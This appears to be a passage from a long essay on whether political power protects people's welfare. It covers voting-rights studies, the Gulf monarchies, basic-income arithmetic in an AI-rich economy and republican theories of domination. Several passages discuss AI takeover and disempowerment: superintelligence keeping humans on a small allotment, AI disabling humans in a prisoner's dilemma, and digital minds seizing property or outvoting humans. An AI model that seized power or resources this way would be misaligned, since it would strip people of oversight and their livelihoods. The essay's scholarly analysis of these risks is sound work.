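In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Postbellum US South*, Naidu (2012) compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where one state had adopted a poll tax or a literacy test and the other hadn't. Each law cut turnout by 8–22%. The number of teachers per child in Black schools then fell by 10–23%, with no significant change in white schools. Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their yearly income, while landowners gained 12%. The teacher figures come from school records, but the income estimates depend partly on an economic model, so they are less certain.

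The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished literacy tests, which officials had used to refuse to register Black applicants whether or not they could read. Seven of the eleven southern states still had the tests, according to *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, NBER 2012, published 2014). The paper compares counties with many and few Black residents, in states with and without the tests. Between 1964 and 1968, Black voter registration rose from 34% to 57% in the states that lost their tests and from 60% to 71% in the others.

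State governments then sent more money to places with many Black residents. For every 10 percentage points of Black population, a county in a former literacy-test state received about 5% more state money per person over the next fifteen years than a similar county elsewhere. For the average county this meant 12.4% more. Since nearly 40% of local revenue in the South came from the states, local budgets grew by roughly 5%. Most of the money was for schools, and more Black teenagers enrolled.

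Few Black politicians sat in southern legislatures at the time, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace, who had promised permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters in the 1970s.

A lot else was happening in the South after 1965, including school desegregation and a large civil rights movement. Cascio and Washington still find the effect after allowing for several of these changes, but they acknowledge that they can't prove the two groups of states would otherwise have developed alike. They also measured money that went to counties, so white residents presumably got some of it.

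### Democracy, growth and health across countries

Studies of whole countries measure more than the effect of voting rules, because a country that becomes democratic also changes its courts, press and leadership. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They found that income per person was about 20% higher 25 years after a transition than it would otherwise have been, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

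Countries often democratize during an economic crisis, which makes the effect of democracy hard to measure. Researchers who ignore the crisis may mistake an ordinary recovery for a benefit of democracy, or blame democracy for low incomes that the crisis caused. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries with similar recent growth. They also used regional waves of democratization to predict when each country would democratize, since a wave among its neighbors doesn't depend on the country's own economic prospects. With all their methods, they estimated that democracy raises GDP per person by 20–25% in the long run.

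In *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, Eberhardt showed that the estimated effect of democracy on growth changes when a small number of observations are dropped. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a lasting benefit, but only about half as large. Both estimates are of average income, which can rise even if the poor gain nothing.

Adults also seem to live longer in democracies. Besley and Kudamatsu (2006) found a strong correlation between democracy and life expectancy, even among countries that started with similar levels of education. In a 2019 article in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and co-authors examined adult deaths in 170 countries and estimated that the average country's gain in democratic experience over twenty years had cut deaths from heart disease and strokes by about 10%. They think elections matter more for these illnesses than for childhood infections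 because patients need years of care from a national health system, and foreign donors rarely pay for that care. This sounds plausible, but countries that stay democratic for decades probably have other strengths that help their hospitals.

*Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross, 2006) presents the main challenge. It uses infant and child deaths because they happen mostly in poor families and governments record them more reliably than poverty. In 44 countries that became democratic between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 7.4% in the five years after the change, compared with 10.7% in the five years before.

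Ross argues that earlier studies favored democracy because they left out dictatorships that had performed well, which often publish few statistics. In 2000, dictatorships with plenty of data had an average child mortality rate of 125, compared with 85 for those with little data. Leaving out those with little data raises the average for all dictatorships from about 112 to 125. One well-known study also excluded six rich oil-funded autocracies, where infant mortality had fallen by 82% since 1970, compared with 43% in other autocracies. After filling in the missing data and allowing for lasting differences between countries, Ross found that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths.

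Later studies have not settled the question. Across 167 countries between 1961 and 2011, mortality among children under five was lower in more democratic periods, even after corrections similar to those Ross recommended. *Democracy Reduces Inequality* (Ho, Mabeu and Pongou, 2026) compared children within the same families in Africa and found that democratization narrowed the gap in survival between more and less vulnerable infants.

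### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from assuming that democratization has the same effect everywhere. In 21 of the 61 countries that became democratic and stayed so for at least five years, child deaths fell faster than the earlier trend implied. They fell more slowly in eight, and the trend did not measurably change in 32. Madagascar had 29% fewer child deaths than expected, while Chile had almost 50% more. The average effect across such different countries is close to zero and is a poor guide to the effect in any one country.

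Who gains power also matters. The voting-rights studies each follow a particular group that gained or lost votes, such as Brazilians who struggled with paper ballots. When a dictatorship falls, the middle class may gain more influence than the poor. Ross suggests that democracies spend more on health and education, but that much of this spending helps families who previously paid for private care. When such a family switches to a free public clinic, it saves money, but the number of children who see a doctor does not rise.

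Brazil may have avoided this problem because richer people there mostly kept using private care, so new public money went to clinics that the poor already used. This could explain why Fujiwara found a benefit for less educated mothers while Ross found none for the poor in general.

Time is another likely reason. Gerring, Thacker and Alfaro's *Democracy and Human Development* (2012) found that infant mortality was linked to a country's long-term history of democracy but not strongly to its current form of government, according to the abstract quoted by The Society Pages. New democracies may need decades to build parties and health services, and several formerly communist countries went through an economic collapse first. Voters in São Paulo or Alabama already had working state governments that could spend money within a year or two of an election.

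The voting-rights studies may also cover cases where the benefits were unusually large. Two of the three groups that gained votes were American, and extensions of the vote in Europe generally seem to have had much smaller effects on public spending. It seems that political power often helps people get public services, especially when a capable government already exists, but that the size of the benefit varies enormously.

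### The Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman are the hardest cases for premise 5. None lets voters choose the head of government. Kuwait had the most powerful parliament of the six until its ruler suspended it in May 2024. Yet citizens of the richest of these states generally get free health care and schooling, cheap electricity, help with housing and a good chance of a well-paid government job. The World Bank puts life expectancy in Qatar at about 82, several years higher than in the United States. That figure is probably somewhat too high because it includes migrant workers, who are mostly young and often go home when they fall ill.

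The benefits are real, but citizens can lose them without recourse. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death, largely for posts on social media. After an appeal he received 30 years in prison instead. In May 2025 the news agency AFP counted more than 37,000 people who had lost Kuwaiti citizenship since the previous August. Most were women, and many had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis. Such cases affect a small minority at any one time, so average living standards in the Gulf don't reflect them.

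One of several things that protect most Qatari citizens is that there are so few of them. Only about one in nine of Qatar's three million residents is a citizen, and the economy produces roughly $220 billion a year. Giving every citizen $50,000 a year would take about 8% of that, while giving the same amount to every resident would take more than two-thirds.

Gulf citizens also have some influence through family and personal ties. The ruling families are large, have ties of marriage and loyalty to other leading families and tribes, and traditionally hold gatherings where citizens can ask for favors. A Qatari whose cousin works for a minister has some influence, even though no constitution guarantees it. Gulf citizens therefore have more power than their lack of elections suggests, which makes them a weaker counterexample to the claim that people are better off when they have political power.

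Gulf rulers also need their citizens' support. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay, and Qatar raised the basic salaries of citizens in government jobs by 60%. Eibl and Hertog traced most of the Gulf's welfare states to similar threats. Qatar and the Emirates still depend on citizens for defense, and both introduced conscription for male citizens in 2014.

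A ruler can use force against citizens outside his base of support, as Bahrain's king did in 2011. Most of Bahrain's citizens are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni. When large, mostly Shia crowds demanded political reform, the king crushed the protests with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. Bahrain had also recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries, so the government didn't need to rely on Shia citizens to keep order.

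Kuwait's *bidoon*, around 100,000 stateless people, are an even closer comparison. Many descend from families who failed to register as citizens when Kuwait became independent, and they often share a language, religion and relatives with Kuwaitis. They live in the same rich country, but they have not automatically shared in its wealth, because the state has long restricted their access to free schools, government jobs and official documents.

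### Migrant workers in the same states

Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf, but they can't vote and very few can become citizens. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on one employer, who could stop the worker from taking another job. The International Labour Organization counted 50 fatal and about 500 severe work injuries in Qatar in 2020. Pradhan and colleagues (2019) estimated that better protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of the 571 deaths from heart disease among Nepali workers in Qatar between 2009 and 2017.

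Most migrants nevertheless choose to come, and many gain a great deal. The economist Michael Clemens studied Indian men who had applied for construction jobs in the Emirates around the 2008 financial crisis, when some of the jobs disappeared for reasons unrelated to the applicants. He found that going to the Gulf raised the return to a poor family's labor about fourfold. Without any political power, these workers did well compared with their lives at home but badly compared with the citizens around them.

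Migrants already working in the United Arab Emirates benefited from a new legal right, though they still had no vote. From 2011, they could change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's permission. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), found that this raised their earnings by more than 10%, mainly because employers had to compete for them. New recruits earned less because firms wanted fewer of them. Since the gains came through the labor market, the same right would be worth little to people whom no employer wanted.

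Qatar's treatment of citizens and migrants suggests that people don't gain influence simply because others need their work. The country could hardly function without its migrants, but any one of them is easy to deport and replace. Citizens are much less important to the economy, yet the government takes far better care of them.

### Would the vote still help people nobody needed?

None of these studies examined a whole population whose work had lost its value, but they help separate the effect of having the vote from the effect of being needed.

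| Group | Did others need their work? | Change in political power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black southerners around 1900 | Yes | Lost the vote | Fewer teachers and lower incomes |
| Less educated Brazilians from 1998 | Yes | More of their votes counted | More health care and slightly healthier babies |
| Gulf migrants | Yes | None, but some gained the right to change jobs | Far higher pay than at home, with dangerous work and few rights |
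| Gulf citizens | Much less | Little formal power throughout | High living standards for most |

The Brazilian case is encouraging for people who fear automation. A farm worker there did the same job before and after the voting machines arrived, and only the counting of votes changed. Politicians responded to that change, so the vote can help people even when their economic value does not rise. Someone who lives on a pension or a basic income could benefit in the same way, as long as elections still decided who governed.

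The southern case is much less encouraging. White landowners took the vote from Black men even though they depended on Black labor, so doing valuable work was not enough to protect the right to vote. Work and spending did help Black people win it back. In the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, for example, Black passengers made up about three-quarters of the bus company's riders and could seriously hurt its finances by refusing to ride. A group that lost the vote after automation would have less economic leverage, although it could still protest and go to court.

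These studies therefore support keeping the vote, but they can't show that it would survive once governments no longer needed people's work. The Gulf monarchies suggest that rulers might look after people whose work they don't need, even without the vote. But citizens are a small minority in the richest of these states, and the rulers still want them as soldiers and supporters. A ruler with automated security forces could do without both, and the Gulf's experience doesn't yet show whether the payments would continue if only family ties remained.

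## Could people without power live well in a much richer world?

People who had lost all political influence could still live well if the economy grew enormously and a tiny part of it kept reaching them. In an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, 0.1% of output would equal the world's entire output today. Such support would be easy to fund but much harder to maintain, because the people living on it could not force those in power to continue it.

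### How small a share would be enough?

The world currently produces about $14,000 a year per person. The table shows what share of a larger economy it would take to give everyone that amount, or $40,000, if the population stayed the same.

| World economy, relative to today | Share needed for $14,000 each | Share needed for $40,000 each | Time to reach this size at 3% yearly growth | Time at 30% |
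|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 29% | 78 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.9% | 156 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.29% | 234 years | 26 years |

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 size. They think a basic income would then be easier to justify than it is today, because it would pay far more, take a smaller share of output and do less damage to the labor supply.

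But money would buy less of anything that machines can't produce, such as land. In an economy 1,000 times larger, the average income would be $14 million. If people spent 5% of that on land, the average plot would cost $700,000 a year, or 50 times the income of someone on $14,000. That person could have excellent medical care but be unable to afford a place to live. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, similarly argues that once labor and machines cost almost nothing, the owners of land and natural resources receive nearly all the income.

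Support would therefore have to include homes, or the right to stay in them. Housing eight billion people at a suburban density of 2,000 per square kilometer would take almost 3% of the world's land, not counting farms. This is a small share, but nearly thirty times the 0.1% that the money would cost.

### Wants that have a limit

Bostrom and his co-authors call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can fulfill it almost completely. Wanting everyone to have enough food is satiable, unlike wanting to settle as many galaxies as possible. When resources are scarce, a satiable value can lose to a stronger one, as when a government that cares slightly about animals permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. A rich enough government would discourage factory farming if it cared about animals at all.

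The same reasoning applies to people without power. Whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income matters much less than whether it gives anything. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want to make giving nothing as unlikely as possible. They call this goal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. At 0.1%, even an owner with insatiable wants would give up only a thousandth of what they could otherwise have.

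Growth could also make powerful rivals less inclined to fight one another, as Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose two rivals each own half of everything, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. One of them considers trying to seize 90%. If the attempt fails, the attacker ends up with half of what they own today. The attempt is worth the risk if its chance of success, p, satisfies

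$$p\,\ln\frac{0.9\,G}{0.5} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} > \ln\frac{0.5\,G}{0.5}$$

G is the factor by which peaceful growth would multiply total wealth. Without growth (G = 1), the attacker needs a 54% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. With 1,000-fold growth (G = 1,000), the attacker needs 93%, because failure would mean missing out on much more wealth.

This helps countries and companies that are strong enough to resist an attack, but it does little for people who aren't, since an attempt to take what they have would almost certainly succeed. Drexler also acknowledges that some people value having power over other people, and more wealth for everyone doesn't remove that motive.

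### Generosity, savings and a small allotment

Scott Alexander made the most optimistic case that people without power could live well in the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published in January 2026. He treats rule by a few AI owners as a narrow range of outcomes between extinction and abundance for everyone, and writes that even then "you'll be fine". He reasons that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

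The moon is a joke, but the arithmetic works. If one person received 1% of all income in an economy 1,000 times today's size and gave away a tenth of it, everyone alive could have $14,000 a year. But the pledge isn't legally binding. Alexander was also mainly trying to calm well-off people in Silicon Valley, and his argument is less reassuring for someone in a poor country with no connection to any likely owner.

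Hanson's argument relies on people's property rather than on others' generosity. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbors who obey the law and leave their savings alone. It matters much less whether those neighbors share their values. He has also described a future in which "ems", computer emulations of human brains, do all the work. In that future, he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, all humans would soon have to retire, but as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer.

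But many people would have nothing to retire on, because they have no savings or owe more than they own. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. Hanson has also proposed insurance that would pay out if automation took most jobs. Investors who think this unlikely could sell it cheaply, and one of his readers points out that they could afford to pay because they would own the machines. Another asks why anyone should expect a payout if the machine owners had taken over the government. That seems the more serious problem, because the insurance would pay out only when courts might be least able to enforce it.

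Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is about a world in which AI systems, rather than a few people, end up in charge. People mistreat farm animals because they profit from them. Nesov argues that a superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them, and keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. Nesov expects humans to have an excellent life within a small allotment of resources. The main loss would be nearly everything else in the reachable universe, which contains about four billion galaxies.

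But if AI has no use for humans, it also has no practical reason to keep them alive. Nesov accepts that the argument fails unless AI cares about humans at least slightly, and hopes that training on human writing will make it care that much. One commenter calls the balance very fragile, because AI that cared a little less would let humans die out, while AI that cared a little more would share power with them. The balance may be less fragile than that. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources and sharing power takes a large part of them, there are many levels of concern at which AI would keep humans alive without sharing power.

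### Must the powerful care?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of human extinction from AI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that superintelligent AI would not spare humanity simply because the solar system is so large, as some people hope. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. But the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

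Yudkowsky's argument allows for rich people giving things away. He later explained that Arnault could spend $77 on whatever he liked, but that whether he wants to matters far more than the size of his fortune. An AI that wanted to keep humans alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, because eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

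Trade can't replace this concern for people without power. Someone who hopes to sell Arnault a cookie for $77 can do so only if he wants it and can't buy one for less elsewhere. People are in the same position when machines can do their work for less, so they need either property of their own or someone who cares about them.

How well people without power live may depend on the generosity of the rich. Bostrom and his co-authors note that the ten richest Americans were giving away about 10% at the time, twice what the basic income in their paper would take. But donors choose their own causes. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, which did nothing for people who couldn't afford food.

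Foreign aid is a closer comparison, because most of the people it helps can't vote in the countries that pay for it. Rich countries gave about 0.3% of their income as official aid in 2024. The same share of an economy 1,000 times larger would come to about $40,000 a year for everyone alive, so even today's modest rate of giving would be enough if it continued. But hundreds of millions of people still live in extreme poverty, although ending it would by most estimates cost well under 1% of world output. In 2025 the American government closed its main aid agency and canceled more than 80% of the agency's programs, and the patients who lost their clinics had no vote on that decision.

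### Would property rights last?

People who live on their own savings need protection, though they don't need anyone's generosity. A share in a company is an entry in a record, and it has value only while courts and police, or whoever replaces them, enforce it. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a stronger party would gain by taking property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose a plot is worth 100 to the stronger party and would cost 20 to seize. Seizing it would yield 80, so the stronger party does better by leaving it with an owner who produces 90. If the owner produces nothing that machines can't, only the cost of seizing the plot protects it, and that cost would have to rise from 20 to 100 to make seizure unprofitable.

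Law could deter robots from taking people's property. Hanson's main hope is that robots will use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, so that breaking it would put their own property at risk. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, describes how this might happen. For a few decades, AI systems would be better than people at some things and worse at others, so they would have to work with people and would join the human property system. By the time AI systems did all the work, humans could be living on income from land and companies they still owned.

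Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to encourage this. They argue that humans and AI systems now face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer peace but each does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does. They would let AI systems make contracts and hold property, as companies do, so that both sides had something to gain from peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares humans in such a world to South Koreans, who have become rich by trading with the much richer United States. But South Korea sells things Americans want and has a large army, while people with nothing to sell and no army would depend on the shared law alone.

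Property law offers limited protection to people without power, because a legal system can protect property in general and still take it from one group. New Zealand's government confiscated Māori land in the 1860s under laws passed by its own parliament, while settlers' titles remained secure. AI systems, or the people who own them, could likewise respect one another's property claims and ignore everyone else's. They might also be able to take property legally by persuading people to sign contracts they didn't understand.

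In *AI and the Human Condition*, a Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel, Ben Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and the property rules of 2025. If abundance arrives, he expects ideas about ownership to change considerably. He also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone already had every material thing they wanted, and suspects the remaining concern is mostly discomfort at other people having more.

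His question assumes that the owners would tell the robots to provide for everyone. He is probably right that property law would change, but it could change toward either sharing or seizure. The current rules have one advantage in a fast transition, which is that the people who run governments and AI companies own a lot of property and so have reason to keep those rules.

### Could numbers outrun the gift?

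Support that is ample for eight billion humans could become inadequate if they had to share it with trillions of AI systems. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems that are conscious and have interests. Anyone with enough computers could copy such minds in moments, and each might need far less income than a human. If they had the same claim to a basic income as humans, the payment could fall toward what a digital mind needs, which might be too little to keep a human alive.

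Suppose 0.1% of an economy 1,000 times today's size pays for a basic income, which gives each human $14,000 a year. A billion digital minds then qualify as well, and their number doubles every year. In the seventh year, an equal share for each human and digital mind drops below $1,100 a year, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Further economic growth would delay this, but wouldn't prevent it if the number of minds kept growing faster than the economy.

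*Questions about and Objections to* Shulman and Bostrom's paper, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a state could treat everyone fairly without paying everyone the same. It could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This would help while there were few digital minds. Once there were many, the money that supported one human for a day might support a digital mind for a year, and it would be hard to justify giving it to the human.

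Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Both sides could have nearly everything they want, but only after extraordinary growth, since even in an economy 1,000 times today's size, 0.01% is just $1,400 per human. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to keep the arrangement stable, because digital minds with equal votes would greatly outnumber humans and could change the tax and property systems. They suggest limits that might also seem fair if humans could copy themselves, such as requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money to support it, or to share their own vote with their copies.

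Population growth would not dilute the holdings of Hanson's retirees, because someone who owns a millionth of a company still owns a millionth after the population doubles. According to an Econlib account of a conversation with him, the few remaining biological humans might keep a high standard of living while vast numbers of intelligent machines earned barely enough to exist. But that difference in wealth would give the machines an obvious reason to seize the humans' property.

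### How long would support last?

Suppose the powerful do provide for everyone else, and each year there is a 1% chance that they stop for good. The support then has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. In general, the chance that it lasts T years is

$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

where h₁ is the risk of withdrawal in the first year, h₂ the risk in the second year if the support has lasted that long, and so on. The result depends heavily on whether the risk falls over time.

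| Yearly risk of withdrawal | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% at first, falling slowly to 0.5% after a century | 50% | 9% |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower each year than the year before | 82% | 82% |
| 1% for 50 years, then 2% | 22% | Almost none |

In the third row, almost all the danger comes in the first few decades, and support that survives them will probably last indefinitely. The risk might fall over time if support became a habit that nobody thought of ending, or if rulers felt so secure that they had no reason to economize. It might also rise, because the first owners of advanced AI would have grown up among ordinary people and have friends and relatives among them, while their great-grandchildren might not. The Gulf monarchies have provided for their citizens for decades, but they have still wanted those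 citizens as soldiers and supporters.

How long the support lasts also depends on how many people would have to agree to end it. If ten owners could each afford to support everyone, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of stopping, the chance that at least one would still be paying after a century is 99%. If any one of the ten could stop the payments for everybody, the chance that they would last the century is 0.004%. Spreading wealth and power among even a few owners could therefore help people who have none, as long as one owner can't prevent another from giving. Real owners would not be fully independent, since they might come to share an ideology or all follow the advice of similar AI systems.

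These calculations treat a withdrawal of support as permanent, which it rarely is for people who can vote or strike. If people had a 1% chance each year of losing support and, once they had lost it, a 10% chance each year of winning it back, they would have it about 91% of the time in the long run. Much of the value of political influence may lie in this ability to reverse a bad decision, which people without power would lack.

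### Alaska's dividend and other attempts at permanence

Alaska has tried to make payments to its residents last by putting public wealth in a fund. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and related income. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution didn't mention the dividend, and an ordinary law set its formula.

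The dividend was very popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on the state government. But oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell from an expected $2,050 or so to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the formula didn't bind the government, because legislators had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised much larger dividends, but legislators continued to set them below the formula in most years. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth about 30% as much after inflation. The fund grew from about $55 billion to more than $80 billion over the decade after 2016.

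A growing fund didn't guarantee Alaskans a growing dividend, even though they could vote. They also wanted schools, roads and no state income tax, and the dividend was the easiest thing to cut. Most of the money still went to services they used, so this was much milder than a ruler keeping the money. The principal, which the constitution does protect, has remained intact. The dividend formula lasted 34 years before its first cut. If that is typical, the yearly risk of a cut is about 3% and the chance of lasting a century without one is only about 5%, but a single case is a very rough guide.

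Constitutional protection doesn't always hold either. When India became independent, the rulers of more than 500 princely states gave up their territories and armies in return for tax-free pensions, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the pensions, although they cost well under 1% of the government's budget. Many Indians had good reasons to resent hereditary payments in a very poor country, but the princes had been promised the pensions and by then had no way to enforce that promise.

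Another approach, which Imas prefers, is to give people capital, so that no legislature has to approve a payment each year. Russia did something similar in 1992, when it gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash or doubted the shares would be worth anything, and a few buyers built up large holdings. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, but someone would then have to manage the shares for them, and that manager would have some of the same power as the politicians in Alaska.

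All of these schemes need money. A tax on capital could provide it, unless owners blocked the tax or moved their investments abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead. AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents from a customer's $1 bill. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, to avoid discouraging investment. The companies that run the data centers would check the token counts. Where they couldn't, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. If that also failed, auditors would inspect the AI system.

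Each country would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without an AI industry could raise revenue too. Someone who ran an open model on their own computer would be harder to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They limit their proposal to a period when humans still account for most consumption. If AI systems and their owners mainly traded with one another, a tax on human customers would collect a shrinking share of income.

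They also urge governments to pass the tax early, before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters have more influence now than they would after full automation, and an existing tax is usually easier to keep than a new one is to introduce. But a later government could keep the tax and stop sharing the revenue. The tax also wouldn't give that government much reason to keep people well off. If it paid someone $100 and they spent it all on AI, the government would get back less than $10 in tax.

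AI might make promises harder to break. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement with humans and would design their successors to want the same. If this worked, the yearly risk of withdrawal could fall close to zero, which no earlier constitution or fund has managed. It would also be very hard to correct mistakes such as a payment that didn't keep up with the price of land, or a rule that left out people like Kuwait's *bidoon*. Anyone given the power to correct such mistakes might also be able to end the payments.

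## Is powerlessness bad for people who are well off?

Powerlessness may be bad even for people who are rich and safe, but this is harder to show than the practical benefits of voting, such as better schools or health care. A retiree in a very rich world might have a comfortable home, good doctors, plenty of friends, and an income that the owners of AI will never stop paying, but no influence over how they run her society. Whether this makes her life worse depends largely on what makes a life good.

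### Theories of welfare

Hedonists would say that the retiree loses nothing unless powerlessness makes her feel anxious, humiliated or bored. Some people might even like being powerless. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who expected people to want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time".

The best-known objection to hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. But the retiree's friendships and hobbies are real, so someone who rejects the machine could still think she lacks nothing important.

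According to desire theorists, losing a say in politics harms the retiree if she wants one, even if she never finds out, as when someone secretly rigs the elections she votes in. If politics bores her, she loses nothing. Oddly, this implies that people could escape the harm by ceasing to care. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) discusses a similar problem that Isaiah Berlin raised about freedom. If people were free whenever nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted, prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison. Some desire theorists therefore ignore wants that people have only because they adapted to a lack of options. This exclusion is hard to apply to the retiree, who may have lost interest in politics because it is dull or because nothing she did made a difference.

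Objective list theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include taking part in the political choices that govern one's life. John Finnis's seven basic goods include knowledge, friendship and play, but not political influence. Even a list that includes influence doesn't settle how much influence matters. The retiree might have lost her political influence but gained forty healthy years, and many people would accept that exchange.

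### The kindly master

Philosophers in the republican tradition think that power over a person matters even if nobody uses it. Pettit starts with a Roman slave who has a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. He equates freedom with non-domination, which means that nobody has an unchecked ability to interfere in one's life. Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will.

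The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), also by Pettit, gives the example of American colonists who might have owed the British Parliament only a penny in tax. They could easily afford the penny, but they objected to Parliament's power, because if it could take one penny without their consent, it could also take their last.

Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for freedom. People should be able to look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. He also wants the law to guarantee basic needs, because people without food or housing may have to rely on a philanthropist. By this standard, someone who lived on a pledge like Amodei's would be unfree, however generous the pledge was.

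*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the argument to AI far more capable than humans. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if the AI were kind, because they are free only if it is unable to harm them. The same reasoning applies to humans who own AI.

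This also raises a problem with the retiree's case. Her income could be secure because the owners will never want to stop paying, in which case they still dominate her. Or it could be secure because a court would make them keep paying. Then they don't dominate her over her income, but she has an enforceable right, which is a form of political influence. People who are completely secure against their rulers but have no influence may therefore be rare.

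Luck replies to Sparrow that domination by the right kind of agent might not be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in their choices. He also imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy alien civilizations. He argues that this future goes better if an AI could stop the attack, even though that AI would dominate people. He concludes that people should want a lot of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop them when there is good reason to.

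These examples show only that the benefits of domination can outweigh the harm it does. They also depend on a ruler who interferes only when it is right to, and Luck is not confident that even a friendly AI would be like that. There is less reason to expect it of a few people who happen to own AI companies.

A more serious difficulty for premise 5 is that Pettit's theory is about freedom and justice, and he distinguishes freedom from happiness. Someone could agree that the retiree is unfree, and even that the owners wrong her, but still think her life goes as well as a citizen's. To show that domination harms her, a republican has to add that freedom is part of a good life or that depending on others spoils it. Sparrow suggests that dependence could do this because people who know that someone can overrule them tend to flatter that person and find it harder to make plans.

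### Equal standing

Relational egalitarians care more about how people relate to one another than about how much each person has. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the purpose of equality is to end oppression and create a community of equals, not to compensate people for bad luck. On this view, giving the retiree as much money as the owners have would not be enough if she still had to obey them.

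In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects several common defenses of democracy, including that it gives people what they want and that it lets them govern themselves. He values it mainly because it helps people relate as social equals. In *Replies*, an answer to critics of his later book, he discusses inequalities that come from a society's institutions and shared ideas. One remedy is to give everyone equal influence over those institutions and ideas. Another is to change them so that they no longer give some people more power, authority or undeserved regard than others.

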